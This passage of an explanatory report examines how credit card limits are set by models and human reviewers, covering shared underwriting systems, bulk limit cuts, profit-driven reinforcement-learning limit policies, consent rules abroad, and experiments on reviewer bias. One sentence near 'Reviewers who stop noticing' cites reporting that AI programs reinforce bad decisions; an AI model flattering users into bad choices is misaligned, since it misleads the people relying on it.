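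House prices also began to move together in places where lenders used the same system. Suppose two counties each have a different lender with 10% of the market, and both lenders adopt Loan Prospector. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's estimates imply that the correlation between the counties' yearly house price growth would rise by 0.16, on a scale where 1 means perfect step. Most counties had far less overlap, and a one-standard-deviation increase in shared use raised the correlation by only about 0.006. Growth in lending became more synchronized too. Fannie's system began with the old rules, but it still had about half as much effect on house prices for the same overlap. Removing lenders' discretion may by itself have made them behave more alike.

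The study is good evidence that lenders who share a model change their lending together, but only indirect evidence that they make the same errors, because it does not establish that the looser rules were a mistake. Card lending also lacks the feedback from house prices, and large issuers build many of their own models. But those models use data from the same few credit bureaus, so when pandemic aid inflated credit scores, it affected every issuer that used the scores.

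### Cutting limits in bulk

In a recession, a card issuer can take back credit it has already offered, which an auto lender can't do. According to the CFPB's *New report explores the impact of credit card line decreases on consumers*, which summarizes a June 2022 study, issuers cut limits more often in the Great Recession and again at the start of the pandemic. Cuts were four times as common for customers who had recently missed a card payment, but about 67% of the customers whose limits were cut had no recent card delinquency.

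That 67% is not an error rate, because an issuer may have seen other warning signs, such as rising balances, and cuts are meant to come before the customer misses a payment. But the median cut was severe, removing about 75% of the credit on the affected card. Afterward, the median customer in every score group below superprime was using 94% of the limit.

Cutting a customer's credit limit can lower their credit score because it increases the share of available credit they are using. American Banker's *Card issuers resisted slashing credit limits during pandemic* reports a CFPB estimate that a severe cut could lower the score by 9 points. The CFPB also notes that credit reports don't show whether an issuer cut a limit because of the customer's risk or for its own reasons. One bank's general caution can therefore raise the customer's estimated risk in other banks' models.

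Despite fears of losses, delinquencies declined in 2020, helped by government stimulus, according to *Credit line management* from the Consumer Bankers Association, a bank trade group. Issuers briefly cut more credit limits than they raised that spring, but the overall pullback was mild. Total US card limits had passed $4.5 trillion in 2019. They fell only slightly in 2020 and stayed above their 2018 level, according to RegReport's *CFPB credit card debt dropped digital engagement rose during pandemic* (2021).

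These figures do not separate cuts that a model selected from cuts that managers ordered, so they cannot show whether models or managers would choose cuts better. A model trained on the 2008 recession might well have predicted heavy losses from the unemployment of 2020, and so might an experienced manager. When neither has a reliable forecast, pausing limit increases is a safer first step than cutting limits in bulk. If the pause proves unnecessary, the bank loses some revenue for a few months, whereas an unnecessary cut can leave a customer with a card close to its limit and a lower credit score during a recession.

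## What the limit is set to achieve: bank profit and customer debt

A model can predict repayment correctly and still set a limit that harms the customer. Suppose someone borrows $6,000 on a card at 27.5%, buys nothing more with it, and pays only the usual minimum of interest plus 1% of the balance each month. After ten years, they have paid about $9,600 in interest and still owe about $1,800. A model that predicted no default was right, and the bank has profited. Neither fact shows whether the customer benefited. That depends on things like whether they spent the money repairing a car they needed for work or on purchases they soon regretted.

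The problem is sharpest when a bank raises the limit on an open account, because the customer usually hasn't asked for more credit.

### Who gets the increases

About 12% of US credit cards get a higher limit each year, according to Bord and colleagues. This adds about $160 billion of available credit, roughly half as much as new accounts add. Banks initiate about 80% of the increases. In a typical recent quarter, they raised the limits of almost 4% of customers who carried a balance, compared with 2% of customers who paid in full. Increases that customers requested were equally common in both groups, so the difference comes from the banks' choices.

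Banks are most likely to raise the limits of customers whose revolving debt is between 30% and 70% of their limit. With income, credit score and other account features held constant, that much debt raises the chance of an increase by about as much as a 60-point improvement in credit score. This makes commercial sense because revolvers generate most of the profit on cards, but those who have nearly used up their limit are more likely to default. Bord and colleagues had no data on the customers' other debts, which the banks may have taken into account.

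The "low and grow" strategy, which raises the average subprime limit from $700 to $2,700 in five years, relies on what the bank learns in the first few months. About two-thirds of cards that carry a balance in their first ten years do so within six months, while only about a third of accounts that ever fall 30 days behind do so that early. The bank therefore learns who will pay interest sooner than who will struggle, yet almost 33% of all increases on subprime cards come in those first six months.

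Much revolving debt depends on credit limit increases made after the card was opened. Bord and colleagues counted only the part of each revolving balance that exceeded the card's original limit. By that measure, increases made possible 60% of revolving debt on subprime cards and 12% on superprime cards. The share was higher at banks that mentioned AI or machine learning more often in their annual reports. Such mentions are a crude measure of the technology a bank uses, and banks that write more about AI may differ in other ways.

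### Learning a limit policy by trial and reward

A bank can set profit as a model's goal and have it learn which customers to favor, without instructing it to seek out borrowers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earned higher rewards. Bord and colleagues compare this process to the large experiments that card issuers already run on their limit rules.

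Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning*, built such a program with data from Rappi, a Latin American delivery app that also issues credit cards. The program's input for each customer, called the "state", includes the customer's use of credit, payments, spending, missed payments, limit and interest rate over the past three months. It also includes how much the decisions already made about other customers have changed the company's provisions, the money it sets aside for expected losses. The program then either keeps the limit or raises it by a fixed percentage.

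The reward for an increase is the expected profit over the next three months with the increase, minus the expected profit without it. Expected profit is:

3 × i × R × (1 − p) − p × L × [B + k × (C − B)]

Here i is the monthly interest rate, R the predicted average balance, p the probability of default, L the share of the debt the lender would lose, B the current balance, C the credit limit, and k the share of unused credit that people typically draw before defaulting.

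A hypothetical customer owes $300 on a $1,000 limit at 3% a month. If the limit rises to $1,500, the predicted balance rises to $400. In this example, L is 85% and k is 50%.

| Probability of default | Extra expected interest | Extra provisions | Reward for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8.82 | $4.25 | $4.57 |
| 6% | $8.46 | $12.75 | −$4.29 |

The program should raise the safer customer's limit and leave the riskier customer's limit unchanged. The formula counts all the interest either customer pays as a gain, whether that customer is glad to have borrowed the extra $100 or wishes the bank had never offered it.

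The program learns by estimating the value of each action in each state. After every decision, it moves the estimate slightly toward the reward it received plus the highest estimated value from the next state. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but one time in ten it picks at random, in case the other action is better. Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues used a version called Double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates and checks one against the other, because a single set tends to overrate actions that did well by luck.

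The researchers trained the program on simulated customers, since raising real limits at random would have treated people badly and each result would have taken three months. In the simulation, the program earned more than several simpler policies, including raising everyone's limit and imitating Rappi's past decisions. It recommended increases for 19% of customers, mostly those using 20% to 40% of their limit, and was more likely to recommend them for customers who paid higher interest rates. It also recommended increases for many who paid nearly their whole balance. The researchers suggest that these customers might spend more after an increase and start paying interest.

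These results depend on the accuracy of the simulator, whose errors in predicting balances added up to 54% of the balances. The program also moves from one customer to the next instead of following each one over time, so debt that becomes a burden after the three months never reduces its reward.

A longer horizon doesn't solve this if the goal stays the same. In *AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit*, Bousoulas and Grassitelli (2025), both of Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg, simulated subprime and near-prime cardholders in Germany over a 24-month horizon. Their two programs could hold a limit or raise it by up to 40% at a time, but could not cut it. Limits began between €100 and €500 and ended at about €8,400 under one program and €8,800 under the other. The programs used each customer's default risk, use of credit and current limit, but not their income.

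The simulator assumes that people use a larger share of their credit as the limit rises. Under the paper's example settings, before adjustments for risk and random variation, a customer owes about €21 on a €300 limit and about €3,080 on an €8,400 limit. A program rewarded for the interest on those balances will learn to raise limits. Real customers might not borrow that much, or be able to afford to.

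Neither study shows what American issuers do. Bord and colleagues come closer, because they also simulated a lender that chose the most profitable rule for raising limits. That lender gave the most increases to customers with moderate revolving debt, much as real banks do. A bank can therefore end up targeting people in debt without anyone intending it.

### Whether the higher limit causes the debt

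The American finding is that revolving debt rises by about 30% of the added limit. This doesn't prove that the increase caused the borrowing, because banks may raise limits for people who were about to borrow anyway. A randomized experiment can rule out that explanation.

*Consumption Response to Credit Expansions* (Aydin, 2022) reports an experiment with 45,307 customers of a large Turkish bank. The bank had already approved all of them for an automatic credit limit increase. A random 32,624 went on to the final steps of the process, while the bank withheld automatic increases from the other 12,683 for nine months. According to Aydin, the increase averaged $1,600, or 145% of monthly income. Customers borrowed an extra 11 cents per dollar of new limit in the first quarter and 28 cents by the third year.

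This is strong evidence that higher limits cause more borrowing among the people whose limits a bank's rules would raise. The long-run figure is close to the American one, although Turkish cardholders use installment plans heavily.

Most of these customers were not short of credit. In the experiment's appendix, Aydın reports that 72% already had unused credit at least equal to the amount the bank added. Increases at this bank did not predict income growth, and 97% of the customers had received one before, so it is unlikely that they took this one as a sign that their income would grow.

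Aydin concludes that people treat unused credit as savings for an emergency. Someone who wants $2,000 in reserve can borrow more after the limit rises and still have $2,000 left. On this account, the extra debt is a sensible choice. Bord and colleagues think poor self-control may explain similar behavior. Both explanations predict more borrowing by people far from their limit, so the borrowing alone cannot show whether the increase did harm.

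Some evidence from Brazil favors the less comfortable explanation. In 2011, government banks began offering public sector workers loans repaid from their wages. Garber, Mian and colleagues found in *Consumption Smoothing or Consumption Binging?* that the program raised these workers' debt by an amount equal to 15% of their initial income. Borrowing against expected pay rises could not explain the increase. However, the loans were not credit cards, and workers received a loan only if they accepted an offer.

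### When more credit makes a customer worse off

To estimate the harm, Bord and colleagues built a model of people who work, save, borrow, sometimes lose their jobs, and eventually retire. Limits start low and rise according to a rule that mimics the banks' observed behavior. "Standard" consumers have no trouble with self-control and nearly always benefit from more credit, because it helps them through bad years. "Tempted" consumers have this level of well-being in each year:

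U = u(c) − λ × [u(t) − u(c)]

Here c is what the person spends, t is the most they could spend by using all their money and credit, and u converts spending into satisfaction. The strength of temptation, λ, is 0.28, an estimate from earlier research on American households. The term in brackets is the satisfaction the person gives up by holding back.

In this model, a higher limit can hurt a tempted person who never uses it. Suppose someone earns and spends $40,000 a year, and u is the natural logarithm. If their unused credit rises from $2,000 to $6,000, the added temptation is as bad for them as cutting their spending by about $790. Many people would find it hard to believe that unused credit does this much harm, but the main result does not depend on it, since most of the harm comes from the extra borrowing and interest.

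The lender in the model sees income, age and borrowing, but not which consumers are tempted. Revolving debt is a good sign of temptation, because 76% of tempted consumers carry card debt, compared with 19% of standard consumers. For customers using more than half their limit, most increases do more harm than good.

The researchers then barred the lender from raising the limit of anyone with revolving debt. Average welfare rose by 1.12%, which means the change was worth as much to consumers as a 1.12% rise in their spending. Tempted consumers gained 3.12%, while standard consumers lost 0.21%. A separate test required the customer's consent to each increase. The table shows how the average gains change with the assumptions.

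| Assumption | Gain from barring increases for revolvers | Gain from requiring consent |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1.12% | 1.16% |
| Leave out the psychological cost of temptation | 0.98% | 1.04% |
| Let the lender choose its most profitable rule | 0.21% | 0.27% |
| Make all tempted consumers unaware of their problem | Little change | None |

The gain from the ban shrinks when the lender can choose its own rule, mainly because the simulated lender grants far fewer increases than real banks do, so the ban stops fewer. For that reason, 0.21% is a poor replacement for 1.12%, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on the lender's behavior. The model also holds interest rates fixed, while a real bank that lost revenue from increases might charge more or offer new customers different limits.

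The model assumes that 40% of people are tempted. This figure was not observed directly but chosen to make the model match US statistics on card debt and default, though it falls within the 25% to 60% range of other studies. If each group's gain or loss stayed the same, the ban would break even with only about 6% of people tempted, or about 21% when the lender chooses its own rule. Some restriction would therefore still be justified if the true share were much lower than 40%, but not if hardly anyone had a self-control problem.

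Agnes Kovacs, one of the researchers, says in King's College London's *New research finds banks' algorithms are driving Americans deeper into debt* that modest regulation could help many households while only slightly restricting access to credit. Standard consumers do lose little in the model, but the ban is more than a slight restriction, because it reduces the yearly chance of a limit increase from about 5.5% to 1%.

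### Asking for consent or barring the increase

US law has no special rule against raising a customer's limit unasked. Bord and colleagues describe several stricter approaches abroad:

| Place | Rule on credit limit increases |
|---|---|
| Canada | The customer must consent to each increase. If the consent is oral, the lender must confirm it in writing by the next statement. |
| European Union | Member states had until November 20, 2026, to ban increases that the customer has neither requested nor approved. |
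| United Kingdom | Lenders may not raise the limit of a customer who has been in persistent debt for 12 months or more. |
| Australia | Lenders may not initiate or even suggest an increase, but customers may request one. |

Singapore and New Zealand also require consent. Bord and colleagues' February 2026 slides still listed the Canadian, British and Australian restrictions as current and the EU's as forthcoming. The EU deadline has now passed, so consent should be required there too, though each country has to put the requirement into its own law.

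Consent leaves the choice to the person who knows what the credit is for. In the model, it works well when tempted people know their weakness and refuse the increase, but those who wrongly expect to control their spending accept it and regret it. Other experiments suggest that 50% to 80% of people are at least partly unaware of their future self-control problems. The benefit of consent falls roughly linearly as that share rises, so the 1.16% gain would shrink to about 0.6% at a share of 50% and about 0.2% at 80%.

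The form of consent also matters. Many of the Turkish customers had agreed in writing beforehand to accept automatic increases, so they had no decision to make when the new limit arrived. Canada's rule at least makes the customer consider each increase. A bank could still weaken this protection by presenting the offer as a reward and making "yes" the easiest button to press.

A ban doesn't depend on customers' self-knowledge, but the British ban is much narrower than the simulated one. It covers customers in persistent debt, meaning those who pay more in interest and fees than they repay of the debt itself. The simulated ban covers anyone with revolving debt in that year, so the 1.12% gain probably overstates what the British rule achieves. The British rule also comes too late for many new customers. If British lenders raise limits as early as American ones do, about a third of increases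 on subprime cards would come before the account was six months old, too soon for anyone to have been in persistent debt on it for a year.

A country could require both remedies, because each covers cases the other misses. Consent applies from the first increase, and a ban protects people who would keep agreeing to increases.

### Would a human reviewer set a different limit?

A bank could more easily afford to review increases than applications. An average bank-initiated increase is about $2,500. At a 4% chance of default, it is worth about $31.50 a year to the bank under the earlier profit formula, while ten minutes of an underwriter's time costs $6.67. The bank would also review only the customers its model had selected, and would not pay for reviews of people it then refused.

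The reviewer would have much the same information as the model. A typical case might be a customer who has used half their limit, has never missed a payment and has a rising credit score. If the reviewer's bonus depends on the profit from approved increases, the obvious decision is to approve. Auto underwriters and Chinese loan officers both responded to how their employers paid them, and a card underwriter would probably do the same.

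None of these studies tested whether reviewers protect customers from limit increases that are profitable but harmful, so it would be unwise to rely on them to do so. A reviewer has a conscience, which a profit formula lacks, and could notice several cash withdrawals just before payday and decide that more credit would be unkind. That could help the customer, but only because the reviewer had ignored the profit target. If the reviewer kept turning down profitable increases, the bank's reports would show it, and a manager would probably ask why.

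Changing the target is more dependable. In the earlier example, raising the safer customer's limit earned a reward of $4.57, and the customer paid about $9 in extra interest over three months. If the bank subtracts 60 cents from the reward for every extra dollar of interest paid by someone already in persistent debt, the reward becomes about −$0.83, and the program stops raising limits for such customers. Someone still has to choose the 60 cents, and repayment data can't determine it because it is a judgment about how much the customer's interests should count.

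People already make decisions of this kind, but well before any individual case comes up. Aydın explains that at the Turkish bank, the sales division first selected customers whose higher limits would add value for the bank, and the risk division then removed those who seemed too likely to default. No division was responsible for asking whether the increase would be good for the customer. Adding a reviewer at the end of that process would not have changed this unless the bank told the reviewer to ask that question and stopped giving them a financial incentive to ignore the answer.

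With those instructions, a reviewer could help customers whom a general rule treats badly. The British restriction applies even when the customer asks for the increase, so it can block someone in persistent debt who needs $800 to repair the car they drive to work. A lender elsewhere could adopt the same restriction as its own policy and refer such requests to an employee whose pay doesn't depend on lending. The employee could ask what the money is for and whether a cheaper fixed-term loan would do.

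## Do human reviewers correct a biased model?

Most experiments so far suggest that reviewers don't reliably correct a biased model, and some reviewers add a bias of their own. The discretion that lets a reviewer approve $800 for a car repair also lets them be more generous to some customers than to others. Many supporters of human review hope that reviewers will use this discretion to notice and correct a model that sets unfairly low limits for women or immigrants. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly to protect people's fundamental rights, including the right not to face discrimination.

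### How a review can keep or create a gap

Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. They may accept the model's output without enough checking (automation bias), which leaves a biased model's decisions uncorrected. They may also override the model more readily for some people than for others (selective override), which can produce unequal results even when the model is fair.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for the same credit limit, and 60 in each group are good risks. A fair model approves those 60, while a biased model approves all 60 good risks in group A but only 40 of those in group B.

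| Model and reviewer | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair model, no reviewer | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Biased model, reviewer accepts everything | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Fair model, reviewer overrides selectively | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Biased model, reviewer overrides selectively | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Biased model, reviewer finds 15 of the 20 wrongly refused | 60 | 55 | 5 |

The selective reviewer approves ten weak applicants in group A and turns down ten sound ones in group B. With the fair model, total approvals stay at 120, so a manager who watches only the approval rate will notice nothing. The reviewer can also truthfully claim to have followed the model in 90% of cases.

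The reviewer in the last row has a hard job because reviewers normally see one file at a time, and nothing in a refused applicant's file shows that the model approved a similar person from the other group. The Heinemeier Hanssons noticed the difference in their credit limits because they could compare two accounts.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses both failures in loan decisions where the model has flagged its prediction as uncertain. A lender may accept a "high risk" prediction despite the flag and so pass on the model's bias. A lender may also refuse someone the model rated low risk. The reason could be facts the model lacked, prejudice, or a general dislike of uncertain predictions, and the decision alone doesn't show which. This is a problem for referral, which sends reviewers these uncertain cases.

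### Early experiments with loans

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran some of the first experiments on this question. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they asked people recruited online to predict whether borrowers would repay and whether criminal defendants would get into trouble before trial. An algorithm's advice could improve the predictions, but participants could not tell how accurate the algorithm was, did not rely on it more when it performed better, and showed bias in how they responded to it.

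In their 2021 follow-up, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, 2,140 participants made decisions as well as predictions. Some decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk assessment made them more cautious about any given level of risk, which reduced lending by 8.3%. In the pretrial cases, a similar shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. A score can therefore change both a reviewer's estimate of risk and how much weight the reviewer gives it.

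The participants were members of the public, so Green and Chen's results left open whether people who lend for a living would do better.

### A test with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested this question with professionals. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. For the lending half of the experiment, they decided how much they would return of a 100-point loan, worth €4.30, that grew to 300 points. They could return between 0 and 300 points, and chose 108 on average. For the hiring half, they added up as many short sums as they could in five minutes.

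The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would perform best. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favored men and slightly favored Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, although other facts can stand in for an omitted trait.

In the summer of 2023, 705 banking professionals and 706 human-resources professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third worked alone, a third saw a fair model's grades, and a third saw a generic model's grades. Those who saw grades were free to ignore them. The bankers earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers paid back, so they had a reason to choose well. The researchers told everyone who saw the generic model's grades that the model took gender and nationality into account, and that relying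 on it could lead them to discriminate.

The bankers gained nothing from the advice:

| Model the bankers saw | Average repayment from the borrowers they chose | Average repayment had they followed the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 points | – |
| Fair | 107.2 points | 114.9 points |
| Generic | 109.8 points | 119.8 points |

With or without a model, the bankers did about as well as if they had picked at random. They mostly ignored the models' advice, although following the generic model would have raised their gain on a 100-point loan from 9.8 to 19.8 points. The models' advantage is probably overstated, because the models were trained on the same 528 people the bankers were judging.

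The model's grades for two applicants could differ by at most two steps. At that gap, participants across both professions chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones.

### What happened to the gaps

Without a model, the bankers showed no measurable preference by gender, nationality or age, and gave more weight to income than the human-resources professionals did. The study reports how each type of model changed the gaps only for the two professions combined, so the published results do not show whether lending decisions became more or less equal.

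In the combined group, people working alone slightly favored women. Gaudeul and colleagues' regression implies that a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. With a fair model, this preference disappeared. With a generic model, choices also moved toward men, but the published accounts differ on how far. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that discrimination against men turned into discrimination against women. A passage in the full report says only that discrimination against men fell.

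Participants also favored people of their own nationality. The regression implies that, without a model, German professionals chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44% of the time, and Italian professionals did so about 51% of the time. The generic models pushed choices further against Italians. The fair models did not remove the German professionals' preference for Germans.

These gaps are small, and the setting is quite unlike a card issuer's. The borrowers' repayments depended on their generosity, whereas a cardholder who loses a job may be unable to pay despite wanting to. The bankers also chose between two people and did not set an amount for either. The experiment is better evidence of how professionals respond to advice than of how much discrimination a bank should expect.

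### How reviewers can follow and ignore the same advice

The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, which ran the study, has summarized it in two ways that seem to conflict. *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", in line with their own discriminatory preferences. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasized that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI system programmed for fairness as one that was not.

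Both are true because the advice had a small effect that was about the same for either type of model. A rough way to picture a choice between a woman and a similar man is:

Chance of choosing the woman = 50% + reviewer's own leaning + push from the model

Suppose the reviewer leans 4 percentage points toward women, and a generic model's better grade for the man shifts the decision 5 points toward him. The woman's chance is then 49%. The reviewer goes against the model in nearly half of such cases, but the model's bias still more than cancels the reviewer's leaning. If another reviewer leans 4 points toward men, the same shift lowers the woman's chance to 41%.

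Participants' own preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount whether they had a fair model, a generic model or none. Those who had told the researchers beforehand that they favored female applicants chose more women, and those who had said they favored Italians chose more Italians.

This simple sum does not explain the result for the fair models. They gave no grade for gender, so the average leaning toward women should have remained, but it disappeared. Perhaps the models' grades for income and education drew attention away from gender, or the explanation about discrimination made people more careful. The experiment did not separate these possibilities.

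Gaudeul and colleagues tested a subtler worry, taken from the economist T. A. Khan, that a fair and accurate model could help prejudiced reviewers discriminate more precisely. For example, a woman might deserve a score of 7 and a man a 6, but the reviewer will choose the man unless the woman is at least two points better. With accurate scores, the reviewer chooses the man. Without a model, the reviewer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and choose the woman. If this happened often, reviewers' personal preferences would affect decisions more with a model than without one. The study found no consistent sign of that.

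Warnings and self-reports were weak safeguards. Participants given a generic model and those given a fair model rated their models equally fair, even though the researchers had told the first group that its model used gender and nationality. Participants who said they relied on the model were no more likely to have followed it. A bank that wants to know how its reviewers use a score should therefore compare their decisions with the model's output rather than rely on what they report.

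### Whose view of fairness the reviewer applies

Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 of the professionals. The interviewees generally saw themselves as representing their employer, and when its guidelines conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the employer first. One German banker, who said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people," looked at how a biased model had reached its recommendation and called the decision "absolutely understandable" from a rational and statistical point of view.

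This makes a reviewer less likely to challenge a profitable bias. In the experiment, the generic model predicted repayment better, at least for the people it had learned from. If a bank gives reviewers such a model and pays them according to repayment, they have to give up income to be fair. The professionals' choices suggest that few were calculating this carefully, but someone who uses the same model every day would have more time to learn that following it increases their income.

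The interviewees also thought they were better than a model at judging individual circumstances, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They got no feedback on whether their decisions or the model's had turned out well. Without it, a reviewer who keeps making exceptions for people of the same nationality may sincerely believe that each exception showed good judgment.

Some of the extra facts that came up in the interviews, such as whether an applicant was married or lived in social housing, might help a reviewer understand a household's finances but could also invite prejudice.

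### When people follow biased advice closely

A more recent experiment found a much stronger influence. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Names and memberships in student and cultural groups signaled whether each candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. All the candidates were men with work histories of similar quality.

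Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favored one group, participants favored the same group in up to 90% of cases. This held whether the bias matched common American stereotypes or reversed them, so participants were not simply using the AI as an excuse for their own prejudices. Even some of those who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could still be influenced by them.

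The result differs greatly from the European one, probably in large part because the studies were designed differently. Wilson and colleagues' candidates were about equally qualified, so the recommendation was one of the few things that set them apart, and participants lost nothing by following it. In the European study, the people being chosen between often differed in income or education. The professionals choosing between them had just stated their own preferences, stood to earn money from a good choice, and knew whether their model used gender and nationality.

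A card underwriter could resemble either group. A reviewer who sees that an applicant has a high income and no debts has a reason to disagree with a low suggested limit. A reviewer with a few minutes for each of two middling applicants has little to go on except the score. A bank that refers applications with scores near the cutoff is sending reviewers these middling cases.

In the résumé experiment, some participants took an implicit association test before screening. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious links, in this case between race and social status. Taking it first led to a 13% increase in the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype. This is somewhat encouraging, but the effect appeared within a single session, so it provides little evidence on whether training would still affect reviewers months later.

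### Reviewers who stop noticing

Bankers have begun to worry about reviewers who approve everything. In June, Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders and industry observers feared "automation complacency", in which inattentive workers miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. In October, Campbell (2026) described in *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* research showing that AI programs reinforce bad decisions and reduce diversity of thought, a related danger for banks' culture and governance.

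Complacency is easy to understand when the model is rarely wrong. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, an underwriter who reviews 48 applications a day encounters about one error. Checking each file closely will usually feel like wasted effort, and more so as the model becomes more accurate.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an earlier recruiting study by Dell'Acqua that found this pattern and called it "falling asleep at the wheel". More experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI. A bank therefore cannot assume its most senior underwriters will be its most alert reviewers.

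Bias is especially hard to stay alert for. A wrong income figure may look odd in the file, but a woman's $4,000 limit looks normal even if a similar man would have received $5,000. A tired reviewer will miss the difference, and a rested one probably will too unless the bank supplies a comparison.

The Joint Research Centre experiment found that people resisted advice, but this is weak evidence against complacency because participants made only 12 choices and never learned whether the model had been right. Complacency grows when a model proves correct week after week. An employee might distrust a new model in the first month and approve its outputs without reading the file a year later.

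### What lenders do with their own discretion

Reviewers who aren't complacent use their own judgment, and lenders' judgment has a poor record on race. Sabrina Howell, Theresa Kuchler and colleagues studied one large example, the US Paycheck Protection Program, in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024). The government guaranteed about $800 billion in loans to small businesses through the program during the pandemic. Private lenders chose which applicants to serve, but the guarantee gave them almost no reason to worry about default.

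Financial technology companies, which processed applications largely by computer, made 17.4% of all the loans in the study but 53.6% of those to Black-owned businesses. Much of that difference came from the businesses' location, industry and loan size. With such factors held constant, Black-owned businesses were still 12.1 percentage points more likely than others to have borrowed from one of these companies. The gap between these companies and small banks was especially large in places with more racial animus.

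Different kinds of businesses may have preferred different lenders, so the banks that changed their methods are more informative. When small banks automated their loan processing, their lending to Black-owned businesses increased, and it increased more where racial animus was higher. This is good evidence that employees' prejudice had been part of the problem. Automation also made small loans cheaper to process and helped banks serve customers farther away, so prejudice was not the whole problem.

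The study supports automating credit limit decisions only indirectly. The program had set rules on who qualified and for how much, and computers mainly checked documents. Unlike a credit limit model, they did not have to predict who would repay, so they had no history of biased lending decisions to learn from. Howell and colleagues found an improvement when banks removed human discretion, but a bank that replaces it with a biased score might not see the same result.

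These findings are still a serious argument against having a person decide every limit. If bank employees treated Black business owners worse when the government bore the risk, they could do the same when a default would cost the bank money and they could cite "risk" as a respectable reason for refusal. Letting reviewers override the model whenever they like would restore the discretion that makes this possible.

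### Recruiters who narrowed a gap

Human review can reduce bias under some conditions. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a model recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the recommendations or ignore them, and could also search the database themselves. They typically contacted about 20 people.

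The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.7 means that a woman in the database was 70% as likely as a man to make the list.

| How the candidates were chosen | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The model's top candidates, with no review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters' choices from the model's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' own searches, ignoring the model | 0.81 |
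| Recruiters' own searches, after checking the model's list | 0.88 |

When recruiters used the model's list, the ratio was 0.85 among the people they contacted from all sources. Among the model's recommendations, the ratio rose with the attention recruiters gave to candidates, from 0.65 for those whose summaries they saw to 0.74 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.79 for those they contacted.

These recruiters could not see a candidate's name, photo, age or gender, which is the most important difference from the other experiments. Not knowing a candidate's gender makes it hard for a recruiter to discriminate against women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned its bias from an earlier period, when recruiters still saw names and photos. If so, the reviewers corrected the model partly because they lacked information that had influenced earlier recruiters.

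Instead of accepting the model's answer, the recruiters could also search for other candidates and put together a list of about 20 people, whereas the European professionals could only choose one of two. A recruiter can notice that a list lacks variety, which is impossible with a single file.

Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers did not run a randomized trial. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. The higher ratio for searches made after checking the list may therefore reflect the kinds of jobs involved. The improvement within the model's own list is more convincing, because it comes from comparing recommendations and choices for the same vacancies. But the ratio doesn't account for how well each candidate suited the job, so a higher ratio doesn't prove that every choice was fairer.

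A card issuer could copy part of this arrangement by hiding names and other personal details from its underwriters. It could also show them a batch of similar customers with the model's suggested limit for each. But the best reason for involving an underwriter was to phone the customer about something like a gap in income, and a call reveals the customer's voice, accent and usually gender. To avoid this, one employee could make the call and record the relevant facts, and another could set the limit without knowing who the customer is.

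## How to test a limit model for bias before it is used

Hiding names from underwriters does little good if the limit the model suggests is already biased. Reviewers seldom notice this bias when they read one file at a time, so the bank has to look for it across thousands of applicants, preferably before any of them receives a limit.

### Why removing sex or race is not enough

The traditional precaution is to leave protected traits out of the data. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, calls this approach largely obsolete because a model can reconstruct the missing trait from other facts, known as proxies. The paper lists postcode, type of phone and spending habits as possible proxies for ethnic origin.

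Suppose immigrants in a bank's records default 7% of the time and everyone else 4%. The model's data leaves out immigration status but includes whether someone uses a money transfer service whose users are 80% immigrants. Using the service doesn't itself affect repayment, but the model will still estimate a 6.4% risk for users because that is their average default rate. This is above the break-even point of just under 5.6% in the earlier profit formula, so the bank refuses them all, including the fifth who are not immigrants and the many immigrants who would have repaid.

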